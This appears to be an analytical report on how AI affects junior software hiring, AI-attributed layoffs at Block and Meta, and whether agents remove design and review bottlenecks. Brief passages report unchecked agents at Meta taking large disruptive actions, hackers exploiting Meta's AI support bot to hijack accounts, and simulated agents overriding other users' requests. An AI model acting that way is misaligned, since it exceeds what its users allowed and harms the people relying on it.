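Remote work is another possible explanation for weak junior employment in jobs exposed to AI, since many of those jobs can be done from home. Other economists, using online profiles and job adverts, found that the link between AI exposure and weak junior employment shrank considerably once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a smaller share of juniors among new hires.

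### Companies that adopted AI and companies that didn't

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares companies by whether they adopted generative AI, which comparisons of occupations leave out. The current version, from May 2026, uses LinkedIn profiles and job adverts from more than 280,000 US companies. It counts a company as an adopter if the company had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the company's work. By March 2025, 10,433 companies had done so. These companies made up under 4% of the sample but had about 16% of the jobs.

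Junior employment at AI adopters and other companies moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. From early 2023 it fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the others. Senior employment had been growing faster at the adopters for years and continued to. As in the payroll data, the fall in junior employment came from slower hiring, and juniors became less likely to leave.

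Many adopters hadn't yet advertised for an integrator when junior employment began to fall, so some of the fall may be unrelated to their own use of AI. When Hosseini and Lichtinger instead count from each company's first such advert, junior employment starts to fall about two quarters later and is 8% lower after two years. They also found that tasks AI can do became rarer in the adopters' adverts for junior jobs after 2023, with no similar change in senior ones. This is direct evidence that juniors' share of the work changed, while most other studies provide only indirect evidence.

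The method misses companies whose employees use AI without a specialist to organise it. Hosseini and Lichtinger think this makes their estimate too low, because some companies in the comparison group are using AI. A company that recruits AI specialists may also be reorganising in other ways that reduce the need for juniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger's figures are similar to Raymond and Dillon's, but this only partly confirms them, because both studies used Revelio's data and would share any errors in it.

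In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark, in eleven occupations that included software developers, and linked the answers to official employment records. Employment of early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen in Denmark too. But employers that encouraged staff to use chatbots hired and lost workers, including early-career workers, at about the same rates as employers that didn't, and the estimates rule out even modest differences.

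This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the fall in junior jobs, but it has limits. About 40% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used them at work anyway, so the comparison group wasn't free of AI. Still, only 7% of those workers used them daily, compared with 28% where employers encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained staff, so a large effect on hiring should have been visible. The employment records stop in December 2024, before coding agents spread, and a chatbot in a browser differs from an assistant inside a code editor.

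### Why the methods disagree

Raymond and Dillon show how much the method matters by analysing the same companies in different ways.

| Comparison | Technical hiring | Technical headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Each buyer before and after its purchase, against companies that hadn't bought | −5% | +2% |
| Eventual buyers against other companies, before and after ChatGPT | −10% | +7% |
| Companies that had reached a review against companies that hadn't | −8% | −2%, not significant |

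The buyers' hiring boom of 2021 largely explains why the first two comparisons suggest that AI reduces hiring but increases employment. The comparison based on contract dates avoids this problem because companies with early and late reviews went through similar booms.

Comparisons between occupations can't separate AI's effect from everything else that has happened to exposed occupations since 2022. Comparisons between companies may miss part of AI's effect, because they remove whatever affects all employers alike. Suppose every company cuts junior hiring by 10% because managers have read that AI will soon do the work, and companies that buy the tool cut a further 5%. A comparison of buyers with other companies would find a fall of about 5%, while a comparison of occupations would find more than 10%. Both results would be correct, but the first measures the effect of buying the tool and the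 second measures the fall across the whole occupation.

The Danish and Copilot results might both be right for this reason, or because they cover different tools and workers. Raymond and Dillon's clearest finding is about junior staff in code-heavy technical jobs, while Humlum and Vestergaard's main estimates combine eleven occupations. But Humlum and Vestergaard report that their hiring and employment findings also hold across the separate occupations, so the mix of occupations is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

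### Why companies cut hiring first

Layoffs cost money and damage morale, but companies have another reason to reduce hiring first. Suppose a company spends $40,000 to recruit and train a junior engineer, whose work is then worth $20,000 a year more than their pay. Hiring that person is worthwhile if they stay more than two years. If AI cuts the yearly gain to $5,000, the company would need eight years to recover the $40,000, so it won't hire anyone new. But it has already spent that money on its current juniors, and each of them is still worth $5,000 a year more than their pay, so it has no reason to dismiss them.

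Raymond and Dillon mention one possible explanation for their results: labour is what economists call "quasi-fixed", meaning that companies have to invest in workers before they become useful. They also compare the results with earlier automation. When German manufacturers adopted robots, young people entering the labour market bore most of the adjustment, while industrial automation in the Netherlands pushed out people who already had jobs. Copilot's early effect looks more like the German case.

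When many companies hire less, existing staff may still be worse off because they have fewer other jobs to go to and their employers have less reason to give them raises.

Hiring can also fall because fewer people leave, even if a company wants the same number of engineers. If 2% of a company's 823 technical workers leave each month, it needs 16 or 17 hires a month to stay the same size. If only 1.7% leave, it needs 14, or 15% fewer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that both hiring and departures have fallen since 2022 at all ages and levels of exposure, so fewer departures probably explain some of the general slump in hiring. They can't explain Raymond and Dillon's result, because departures in that study didn't fall after the review.

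### Hiring on the strength of a forecast

Hosseini and Lichtinger find that junior hiring began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, only months after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies can have reorganised much work around AI. They suggest that managers cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do. In the earlier example, a manager who thinks an agent will take over the junior's work in eighteen months expects to recover only $30,000 of the $40,000, so won't hire, even if current tools haven't saved any time.

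The evidence for this is circumstantial. Companies began mentioning AI more often on investor calls in late 2022, and some prominent American employers said in early 2023 that they were changing their hiring because of it. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that they can't test the explanation directly, and Raymond and Dillon can't separate expectations from real productivity gains. The gradual fall after a review could mean that companies were learning what Copilot can do, or that managers bought the tool because they already believed it would replace juniors.

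Expectations about AI could also explain why early-career employment fell at Danish workplaces whether or not they encouraged chatbot use, since managers can worry about AI without adopting it. But higher interest rates or a shift to remote work could produce the same pattern, so the Danish data can't confirm that expectations caused the decline.

How long the lower hiring lasts depends partly on whether companies acted on a measured gain or a forecast. If a tool saves time, hiring should stay lower as long as the workload stays the same. If managers expected too much, hiring could recover once they notice that the work isn't getting done. Both pairs of researchers mention this possibility, and Raymond and Dillon add that hiring fewer juniors could later leave companies short of senior engineers. A company that stopped hiring beginners in 2023 can start again at any time, but it can't quickly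 give new hires the three years' experience with its systems that earlier hires would now have.

Agents could push hiring in either direction. Raymond and Dillon think agents could deepen the cuts or extend them to more senior engineers, but their data end too early to show whether this has happened. Researchers could use the same method with later data, because software suppliers sell agents and larger usage budgets to existing customers through the same regular contract reviews.

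## What layoffs attributed to AI show

Layoffs ought to be easier to interpret than a slow fall in hiring, because a company that dismisses thousands of people usually explains why. But executives write these explanations for investors and staff, and "because of AI" can mean several things:

- **Realised productivity:** AI already does enough of the work that the company needs fewer people.
- **Expected productivity:** managers think AI will do that work soon.
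- **Paying for AI:** the company wants the money for chips, data centres or subscriptions.
- **Ordinary cost cutting:** the company has too many people for its business and would have cut jobs anyway.

A layoff attributed to AI can have more than one cause, and the causes differ in what should happen afterwards. If AI has taken over the work, the remaining staff should cope without much strain. If managers acted on a forecast of what AI will do, the remaining staff will struggle until the forecast comes true. A company that needs money for data centres can cut jobs even if AI doesn't help its own engineers.

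### Block

*Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported on 7 February 2026 that Block was warning hundreds of employees that they might lose their jobs during annual performance reviews. Nineteen days later, Dorsey announced that Block would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000, and gave AI as the reason.

Coding tools didn't improve that much in nineteen days. Block may have already been preparing the larger cut, since its finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Fortune it "was not an overnight decision". But Block also had a history of ordinary cost cutting. According to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026), it had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, and had repeatedly eliminated jobs, often after performance reviews.

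Block was profitable in 2025, with gross profit up 17% to $10.36 billion and operating income of $1.71 billion. Its shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the morning after the announcement, Kurtenbach reported. A chief executive who expects that reaction has a reason to attribute layoffs to AI rather than to past overhiring.

Block's executives have also given different accounts of the cuts. Dorsey conceded that overhiring explained some of them, but Ahuja later said "I don't think this is about bloat", according to Fortune (2026). The same article links AI to the rise in Block's gross profit per employee, from $750,000 in 2024 to $1 million in 2025 and a forecast of about $2 million in 2026. That measure rises when a company cuts staff, even if its gross profit stays the same. The forecast gross profit of $12.2 billion works out to $2.03 million per employee with 6,000 employees,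 but would be $1.22 million with the original 10,000. About four-fifths of the expected increase therefore comes from the smaller headcount.

Block's cuts also included people who worked on AI (Fortune, 2026). This is some evidence against the idea that Block simply removed work its tools could now do, though a company can also have too many AI specialists.

In a May shareholder letter, filed with Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), Dorsey wrote that production code changes per engineer had risen by mid-April to more than 2.5 times their January level. AI tools reviewed over 90% of proposed changes in the first half of April. One of them, Builderbot, was making 15% of production changes, for which people only made the final decision to release. The rate of incidents after a code change was more than 40% lower in the first quarter than in the quarter before.

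These figures don't measure finished work. If they did, they would more than justify the cuts, since the remaining staff needed to produce only about two-thirds more each to match the old output. An average per engineer can also rise because of who left. Suppose half of a company's engineers make four changes a week and the other half make one, for an average of 2.5. If the company dismisses the second half, the average rises to four, a gain of 60%, even though nobody is working faster. The lower incident rate may likewise reflect smaller changes, which are less likely to break something.

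Block's gross profit grew 22% in the third quarter, and its adjusted operating income, which leaves out various one-off costs, grew 92%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the income growth almost entirely to lending through Cash App, Block's payments app, where new consumer loans grew 40%. Block evidently didn't need 4,000 more people to keep lending growing for eight months, but it would take longer to find out whether it needed them to build its next products. Dorsey was already recommending the strategy to other businesses by August, according to *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026).

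### Meta's Project OT

Meta drew up a plan for much larger cuts, carried out the first part and dropped the rest. Katie Paul's Reuters article *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (August 2026) revealed the plan, drawing on internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people. Zuckerberg and his senior executives devised it at a retreat in Hawaii in January and called it Project OT (Organisation Transformation). AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of people would supervise it. In planning exercises, executives explored cutting many teams by up to 60%. The restructuring would come in two waves, in May and November. One human-resources executive expected it to be at least as big as Meta's cuts of three years earlier, which removed about a quarter of the staff.

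Meta confirmed the project, the two waves and the 60% figure, but disputed what they meant. It told Reuters that the 60% applied to scenarios for certain teams, that the exercise excluded several major units, and that it never intended to cut 60% of the company (The Next Web, *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*). The company said of the scenarios it didn't carry out that "it was never assumed we would" (Arise News, *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave*). This is a fair point about planning exercises in general, but it is less persuasive about the November wave, which Zuckerberg called off only the night before the May layoffs.

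Meta carried out the first wave of layoffs on 20 May, dismissing about 8,000 people, roughly 10% of its workforce. It also moved 7,000 others to AI work. In a memo quoted in Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026), the company promised a "flatter" structure and "smaller teams". Gergely Orosz, in the software engineering newsletter *The Pulse*, reports that infrastructure and product teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to labelling data for AI training, on top of the layoffs. Some teams shrank by 30% to 40%, far more than the company-wide 10%, and struggled with their workload, in some cases because the engineers who knew a system best had been reassigned.

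Meta also reduced its headcount in ways other than layoffs. Meta (2026) reports 78,865 employees at the end of 2025 and 75,472 at the end of June, a drop of about 3,400. The June figure still included about 8,000 people who were being laid off, so the layoffs had not yet contributed to the drop. This fits Meta's plan, which also included closing open positions and pushing out people whom managers rated as poor performers. Once the 8,000 have left, headcount will be about 14% lower than in December, and layoffs will account for just over two thirds of that drop.

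#### More code, more incidents

The Next Web gives the internal data that Reuters obtained, on which Meta declined to comment:

| Measure at Meta | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Time spent dealing with incidents | +70% |

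The first two figures come from a June post by Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. The rise in features is about a sixth of the rise in code changes, the same ratio that Demirer and colleagues found between releases and commits on GitHub. Bosworth's two figures may not describe the same code, so the match is less exact than it looks. Engineers can do valuable work, such as rebuilding a storage system, without adding any feature that users see.

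If the workload is fixed, 36% more features from the same staff would let Meta manage with about 26% fewer engineers, while the 220% rise in code changes would imply 69% fewer. A plan to shrink teams by 60% is therefore much closer to the cut implied by the growth in code than to the one implied by the growth in features. Meta's staff also grew by 6% during 2025, so part of the 36% may come from extra people.

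If Block's 150% rise in code changes per engineer translated into shipped features in the same proportion as Meta's did, each engineer would be shipping about 25% more features, well short of the two-thirds more needed to offset the cuts. Block's engineers may do better than Meta's, but code changes alone aren't enough to establish that.

Block reported incidents per code change, which fell, while Meta reported total incidents, which rose. If Meta had 3.2 times as many changes and 1.4 times as many incidents, its rate per change also fell, by more than half. This estimate is rough because the incidents may come from more of the company than the code changes do. Both companies' figures are consistent with code that is safer per change. But users and on-call engineers are affected by the total number of incidents, and at Meta the time spent on incidents grew faster than that number.

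According to an internal post in April, unchecked agents had taken "large-scale, disruptive actions" that people would be unlikely to take. Infrastructure teams had raised concerns about reliability as early as March, before the layoffs, so the loss of staff can't fully explain the problems, though it probably made them worse. In June, hackers used Meta's new AI support bot to take over prominent Instagram accounts, including a dormant one that had belonged to the Obama White House.

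#### Why the second wave stopped

Reuters couldn't establish what changed Zuckerberg's mind, but any of several problems might have been enough. By May, employees were in open revolt, the data on agents were disappointing, and some investors were asking what Meta had gained from its AI spending. In the company's half-yearly survey, the share of staff with a favourable view fell from 74% to 55%.

Judging by Zuckerberg's later remarks, the best explanation for Meta's original plan in January is that its leaders expected AI agents to raise productivity. At a town hall in July, he told staff that agents' progress over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", but said he still expected benefits within three to six months. He has since promised no more company-wide layoffs in 2026, which doesn't rule out cuts to individual teams that year or cuts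 of any size in 2027.

### Payroll and data centres

Meta's own description of Project OT listed cutting costs as an aim alongside redesigning teams. In March, Reuters reported that Meta was considering dismissing up to 20% of its staff, partly to offset the cost of AI infrastructure and partly to prepare for work done by agents, and Meta called the report speculative (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A Fortune (2026) article that month suggested that any savings would probably go into AI infrastructure rather than to shareholders.

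Meta (2026) expected to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on capital investment in 2026. If each of the 8,000 people it laid off cost $400,000 a year in pay, shares and benefits, the layoffs would save $3.2 billion a year, about 2.5% of the low end of that range.

That comparison makes the savings look too small, because accountants spread the cost of chips and buildings over the years the company uses them. If Meta spreads $130 billion over six years, one year's investment adds about $22 billion to its annual costs, and the layoffs offset about 15% of that. The 20% cut in the March report would have offset nearly 30%. Savings of that size would matter to a finance chief, although no layoff could pay for the whole programme.

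The financial pressure has grown since. In the third quarter, Meta reported revenue 26% higher than a year before, but costs were 68% higher and operating income fell 37%. Not all of the extra cost comes from AI. Meta's second-quarter costs, for instance, included $2.4 billion of legal charges. But a company in this position has a reason to cut payroll even if agents save its engineers no time.

Most employers are not building data centres, so their AI spending puts much less pressure on payroll. The software company that He and colleagues studied was spending $856 per developer on Claude Code each month by April 2026. At that rate, 100 engineers use about $1 million a year, the cost of four engineers at $250,000 each. A company could pay for its agents by leaving four posts unfilled, and a 4% gain in useful output would be enough to break even.

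### What executives admit and deny

Most companies give far less detail. According to The American Bazaar, Amazon cut about 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, and the software company Atlassian cut 10% of its jobs, citing AI. Snap, which runs Snapchat, cut about 1,000 jobs. The chief executive of Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, denied that AI was the cause of its layoffs. Microsoft offered buyouts to employees who volunteered to leave. Layoff counts don't include buyouts, whatever the reason for them.

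Companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down AI's role in layoffs, so their claims and denials deserve equal caution. Executives who credit AI can present a cut as foresight, please investors and, if they sell AI, advertise their products. Those who play it down may want to avoid conflict with employees, regulators and courts. Meta has faced pressure in both directions. In January, Zuckerberg told investors about projects that one talented person could now finish, but since the revolt Meta has run advertisements saying it is betting on people. Twenty-six employees have also sued, alleging that its AI systems singled out workers on medical leave for the layoffs. Meta says that people, not AI, made its decisions about performance ratings and promotions.

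Surveys across companies should be less affected by any one company's publicity. In a survey published by *Harvard Business Review*, 21% of executives said their companies had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% said they had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use.

The survey counts executives rather than jobs, so a cut of 50 people can count as much as a cut of 5,000. Executives whose companies hired too many people in 2021 may also prefer to say they cut jobs "in anticipation of AI," which would inflate the 21%. The 2% is less likely to be too low, because executives who had spent heavily on AI would have good reason to say that it worked.

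New York requires companies to notify the state before a large layoff, and since 2025 the form has included a box to tick if automation such as AI contributed. Employers decide for themselves whether it did, and ticking the box invites attention. The box also doesn't distinguish between reasons for a cut. A company that dismisses people to pay for data centres could truthfully leave it blank, and one that cuts jobs because it expects AI to do the work later could argue either way. The number of ticked boxes is best read as a minimum count of the layoffs to which AI contributed.

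### Cutting before the gains arrive

If companies made most of these cuts in anticipation of AI, the timing is odd, because a company with no other reason to cut would wait until AI could do the work. Suppose an engineer costs $250,000 a year and does work worth $300,000, and managers are sure that an agent will take over that work in twelve months. Dismissing the engineer now rather than in a year forgoes $50,000. If the forecast turns out to be wrong, the company has also paid severance unnecessarily and has to recruit and train a replacement.

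So a company needs some other reason to lay engineers off early. An engineer may already cost more than the work is worth, which is ordinary overstaffing. The company may want the cash now, or expect investors to reward the layoffs. Managers may also prefer one large cut to several small ones, and Dorsey wrote that he would rather restructure "on our own terms" than wait until Block had to. Many layoffs attributed to expected productivity gains therefore probably had another cause as well, with the expected gains affecting their timing and size.

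Orosz argues that when a company lays people off because of AI, those who remain expect the next model to bring another round. The best of them leave first because they can most easily find jobs elsewhere. A company that cuts early, planning to keep its strongest engineers and have agents do the rest of the work, may therefore lose some of the people it was counting on to supervise the agents.

Meta cut about 25% of its staff between late 2022 and early 2023 but, according to Orosz, had as many employees in 2025 as in 2022. It had to grow by about a third to return to its earlier size, and it did so while coding assistants were spreading. The tools of that period therefore didn't stop a large software company from expanding once it had work to do.

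## Whether better agents will remove the limits

Meta grew back to its old size with tools that mostly helped people write code. Agents that also design, review and coordinate might leave less for new hires to do. Many people who expect much smaller engineering teams accept that design, review and coordination limit the gain today, but think better agents will remove those limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggests that AI may acquire the judgement it now lacks, just as it learned to explain jokes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep deciding what to build and taking responsibility for it, however capable agents become.

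A bank needs a person to answer for its payments system, but the number of people it needs depends on how long the work takes. It needs many engineers if each takes a day to check an agent's change well enough to answer for it, but very few if ten minutes is enough. The need for a responsible person therefore protects jobs only as long as checking, designing and coordinating stay slow.

### Eight times as much code

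Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging by May. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines ignores quality. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much more each person was getting done.

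Kwa assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI helped only with coding. In the simplest standard model of production, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, output is then the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of the amount of other work. Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives about 2.8 times the output (8^0.5). If its workload stayed fixed, a company with that gain could manage with 65% fewer people, a slightly larger cut than Meta's planners considered for many teams.

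The coding share of one half is a guess, roughly the median of the values that the people Kwa asked found reasonable. The same formula gives 1.9 times the output at a share of 30%, and 1.2 times at 9%, the bottom of the published range.

Cobb-Douglas also fixes the elasticity of substitution at 1. Kwa repeated the calculation with other elasticities, each time working out how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times as much code.

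| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent coding | Output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The total in the last column barely changes from row to row because the eightfold rise in code depends on both how fast people can code and how much they want extra code. If code is a poor substitute for other work, as in the second row, people soon have enough of it and turn to something else. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would leave them 83% of their time for other work instead of 50%. If code is a good substitute, as in the fourth row, people spend most of the week coding, so a smaller speedup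 explains the eightfold rise, but they do only a third as much of everything else.

The estimates agree this closely partly by luck. For elasticities near 1, a small change in elasticity changes the estimate in proportion to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, where M is the multiple of code produced. This expression is zero when M is about 7.4, which is close to Anthropic's 8. If Anthropic had reported a 30-fold rise, Kwa's equations would give 3.5 to 8.5 times the output for elasticities between 0.5 and 2.

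### How much of the eightfold rise is real

Kwa's own doubts are mostly about the code, because AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's trial of open-source maintainers, the ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI allowed wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing the eightfold rise in code per person by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4. Kwa put that figure into a version of the model in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and output per researcher came to between 1.8 and 2.1 times the old level. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than a factor of about two, because code per person went from 2.5 times the old level to 8 times in the two quarters after the end of 2025, and AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began.

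Some of the extra code may also have little value. Kwa mentions people at METR using AI to build a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, or to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. An agent might write such code twenty times faster than a person, but the code may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. It also wouldn't replace any engineers, since no company would have hired one to write it. Kwa's model assumes that people divide their time sensibly, but some may write more code than their work needs because using an agent is fun.

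Nate Rush of METR disputed the estimate, commenting that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times, "and then the argument falls apart". By the Cobb-Douglas formula, that would be 1.6 times the output per person, compared with Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 times. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was higher, at about four times as much output as without AI, though the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

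### An elasticity of 0.5 or 0.25

Kwa rules out elasticities below 0.5, because they would mean that Anthropic's staff code more than 23 times as fast as before and spend less than 17% of their time coding. Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25 from developers on GitHub. By Kwa's equations, 0.25 would mean a coding speedup of about 270 times and little more than half an hour of coding in a 40-hour week, which doesn't match any description of work at Anthropic.

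But the conflict depends on the eightfold figure. If Rush is right and the real rise is 2.5 times, an elasticity of 0.25 requires only that people code about six times as fast for a fifth of the week, which is easy to believe.

The two estimates also measure different things. The 0.25 describes autocomplete on public projects, while Kwa's elasticity is between coding and all of a researcher's other work, at a company whose staff use the newest agents. Agents also do part of the later work, which makes code look like a better substitute for human effort. If the elasticity really has risen from 0.25 to 0.5, unlimited code would double the next stage's output, instead of raising it by 26%, in the earlier example where that stage relies equally on code and human effort.

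### Anthropic's lower estimate

In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its overall progress by "well short of" a factor of two, and that the gain came mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. Kwa thinks this is compatible with 2.8 times the output per researcher, because AI research also needs computing power, which coding agents don't supply. A rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates the research speedup as the labour speedup to the power of 0.55, with computing power accounting for the rest. By this formula, a 2.8-fold gain in labour speeds up research by about 1.8 times, and doubling the pace of research would take a 3.5-fold gain.

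METR, an outside evaluator, has since looked more closely. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see internal evidence but redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, infer that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times.

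One version of their forecast assumes that the AI-driven speedup was only 1.2 times in May. By Greenblatt's formula, that speedup corresponds to people working about 1.4 times as fast, which is half of Kwa's figure for that quarter. Either Kwa's estimate was too high or agents' contribution grew very quickly over the summer.

Anthropic's position has also changed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

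An insurer shouldn't expect the same gains. Anthropic's engineers build the product they use, get new models before anyone else, and do work, such as training runs, where they can quickly test whether a change helped.

### A better model and the same amount of merged work

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off all customers' access to it for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the gap as a natural experiment. It compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who stayed on Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark.

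Having Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also followed 1,208 developers through five model upgrades in 2026, and their merge rate fell by 0.9 points. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero. In the week after an upgrade, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

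The merge rate had little room to rise, because developers who upgraded were already getting 94.5% of their pull requests merged. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developer who opened them, and 90% had no approval from another account, so a merge in these data mostly means that the developer was satisfied. The weekly count is more informative because it has no maximum, but its interval doesn't rule out useful gains. If each upgrade added 5%, five upgrades would add 28%. Hua also didn't measure time saved, so the results would miss the gain to a developer who merges the usual five pull requests but finishes work earlier.

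The result still needs explaining, because METR's pilot found that people using Fable 5 took about half as long to speed up a script as people using Opus 4.6. METR chose that task, but Hua's developers chose their own, and Hua suspects that they mostly gave agents work the older model could already do. Their pull requests showed no shift towards harder tasks after the upgrades. Hua also cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic in which more than half said they could fully hand over no more than 20% of their work. If Hua is right, a better model will change how many engineers a company needs only once people trust it with harder tasks.

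### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

Agents often write code that passes its tests but that a maintainer would reject. METR (2026) found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing changes that agents from 2024 and 2025 wrote for SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark. This finding overstates the problem in practice because the agents, unlike human colleagues, had no chance to respond to comments.

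The software company Cognition has tried to build a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) described the first version in June, and *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) followed in October. More than 20 experienced open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent gets an informal request and has to work out the rest from the codebase. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, the agent should fix both. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

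Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in October, at 45.5%. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced a model that reached 49.1%. These scores are averages, so they don't mean maintainers would merge about half of the changes. Cognition describes the remaining weaknesses as misjudging what the user wants, breaking unwritten constraints and failing to foresee long-term consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of what engineers find hard to automate is similar.

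Private code may be harder still. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tasks from companies' own codebases, such as getting billing or tax calculations right. The best agent, running Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8%, but the benchmark has only ten tasks.

Agents do much better at design when someone has already defined success. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a University of California, Berkeley benchmark whose creators deleted the central piece of code from each of 48 published computer science papers, then gave agents five hours to write a better one. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 28 cases. This is demanding design work, but each agent had a definition of "better" to work toward.

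To test how well its models choose a direction, Anthropic asked them for the next step at 129 moments when one of its researchers had started down a wrong path. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. An agent with that record is useful for a second opinion, but a company would be worse off letting it decide alone.

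### Automated review

A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change at Anthropic. The company ran it on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer is worth adding. Whether it can replace people depends on how often it would miss bugs that they catch, and Anthropic gives no figure for that.

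Suppose a team's changes contain 100 bugs, of which human reviewers catch 80. Adding an automated reviewer that catches a third of the other 20 leaves about 13. If the team then drops human review, the automated reviewer must also catch at least 73 of the 80 bugs that people used to catch to match human review alone. If it catches 60, the number of bugs that reach users rises from 20 to about 33.

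The company that aimed to double its output came closest to testing whether automated tools can replace human reviewers. It moved much of its code review to these tools, and the share of changes that were reverted stayed the same. Anthropic uses its own automated reviewer on every change, but says human code review has still become a new bottleneck as it produces more code.

### Teams of agents

In September 2026, one researcher and dozens of Anthropic's agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a repeat in November that took 28.7 hours, with one agent leading 999 others and no human directing them. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database, used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

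The first project also had trouble with coordination. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the work, so Anthropic moved them to a platform that tracked which statements still needed proof. The second team needed no such platform, which is good evidence that agents can now coordinate a large project themselves.

But the project was unusually easy to divide and check. People gave the agents 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first proof, and the proof checker Lean verified every step and caught errors immediately. No program can check whether a shop's refund rule is the one its managers would have wanted, so a team of agents building the shop's software would still need people at the start and the end.

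Agents also coordinate less well when they work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated users whose agents had to share things such as a budget. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had an agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents stalled as teams grew, and some overrode other users' requests. Appointing a leader and stating priorities clearly helped when the agents shared a budget. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) similarly reports that agents work well when they can treat one another as tools but stumble when they have to deal with one another as equals. In *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the best model tested completed 52% of long team tasks in a simulated game, though the study used smaller models that are well behind the current best.

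Much of the coordination in a company is between people who want different things. For example, the payments team may want a change that the security team thinks is risky, and someone has to settle it. The evidence suggests that agents can take over coordination within one person's project sooner than coordination between departments. That supports Dorsey's preference for small teams with many agents, but managers would still have to settle disputes between those teams.

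### Forecasts of full automation

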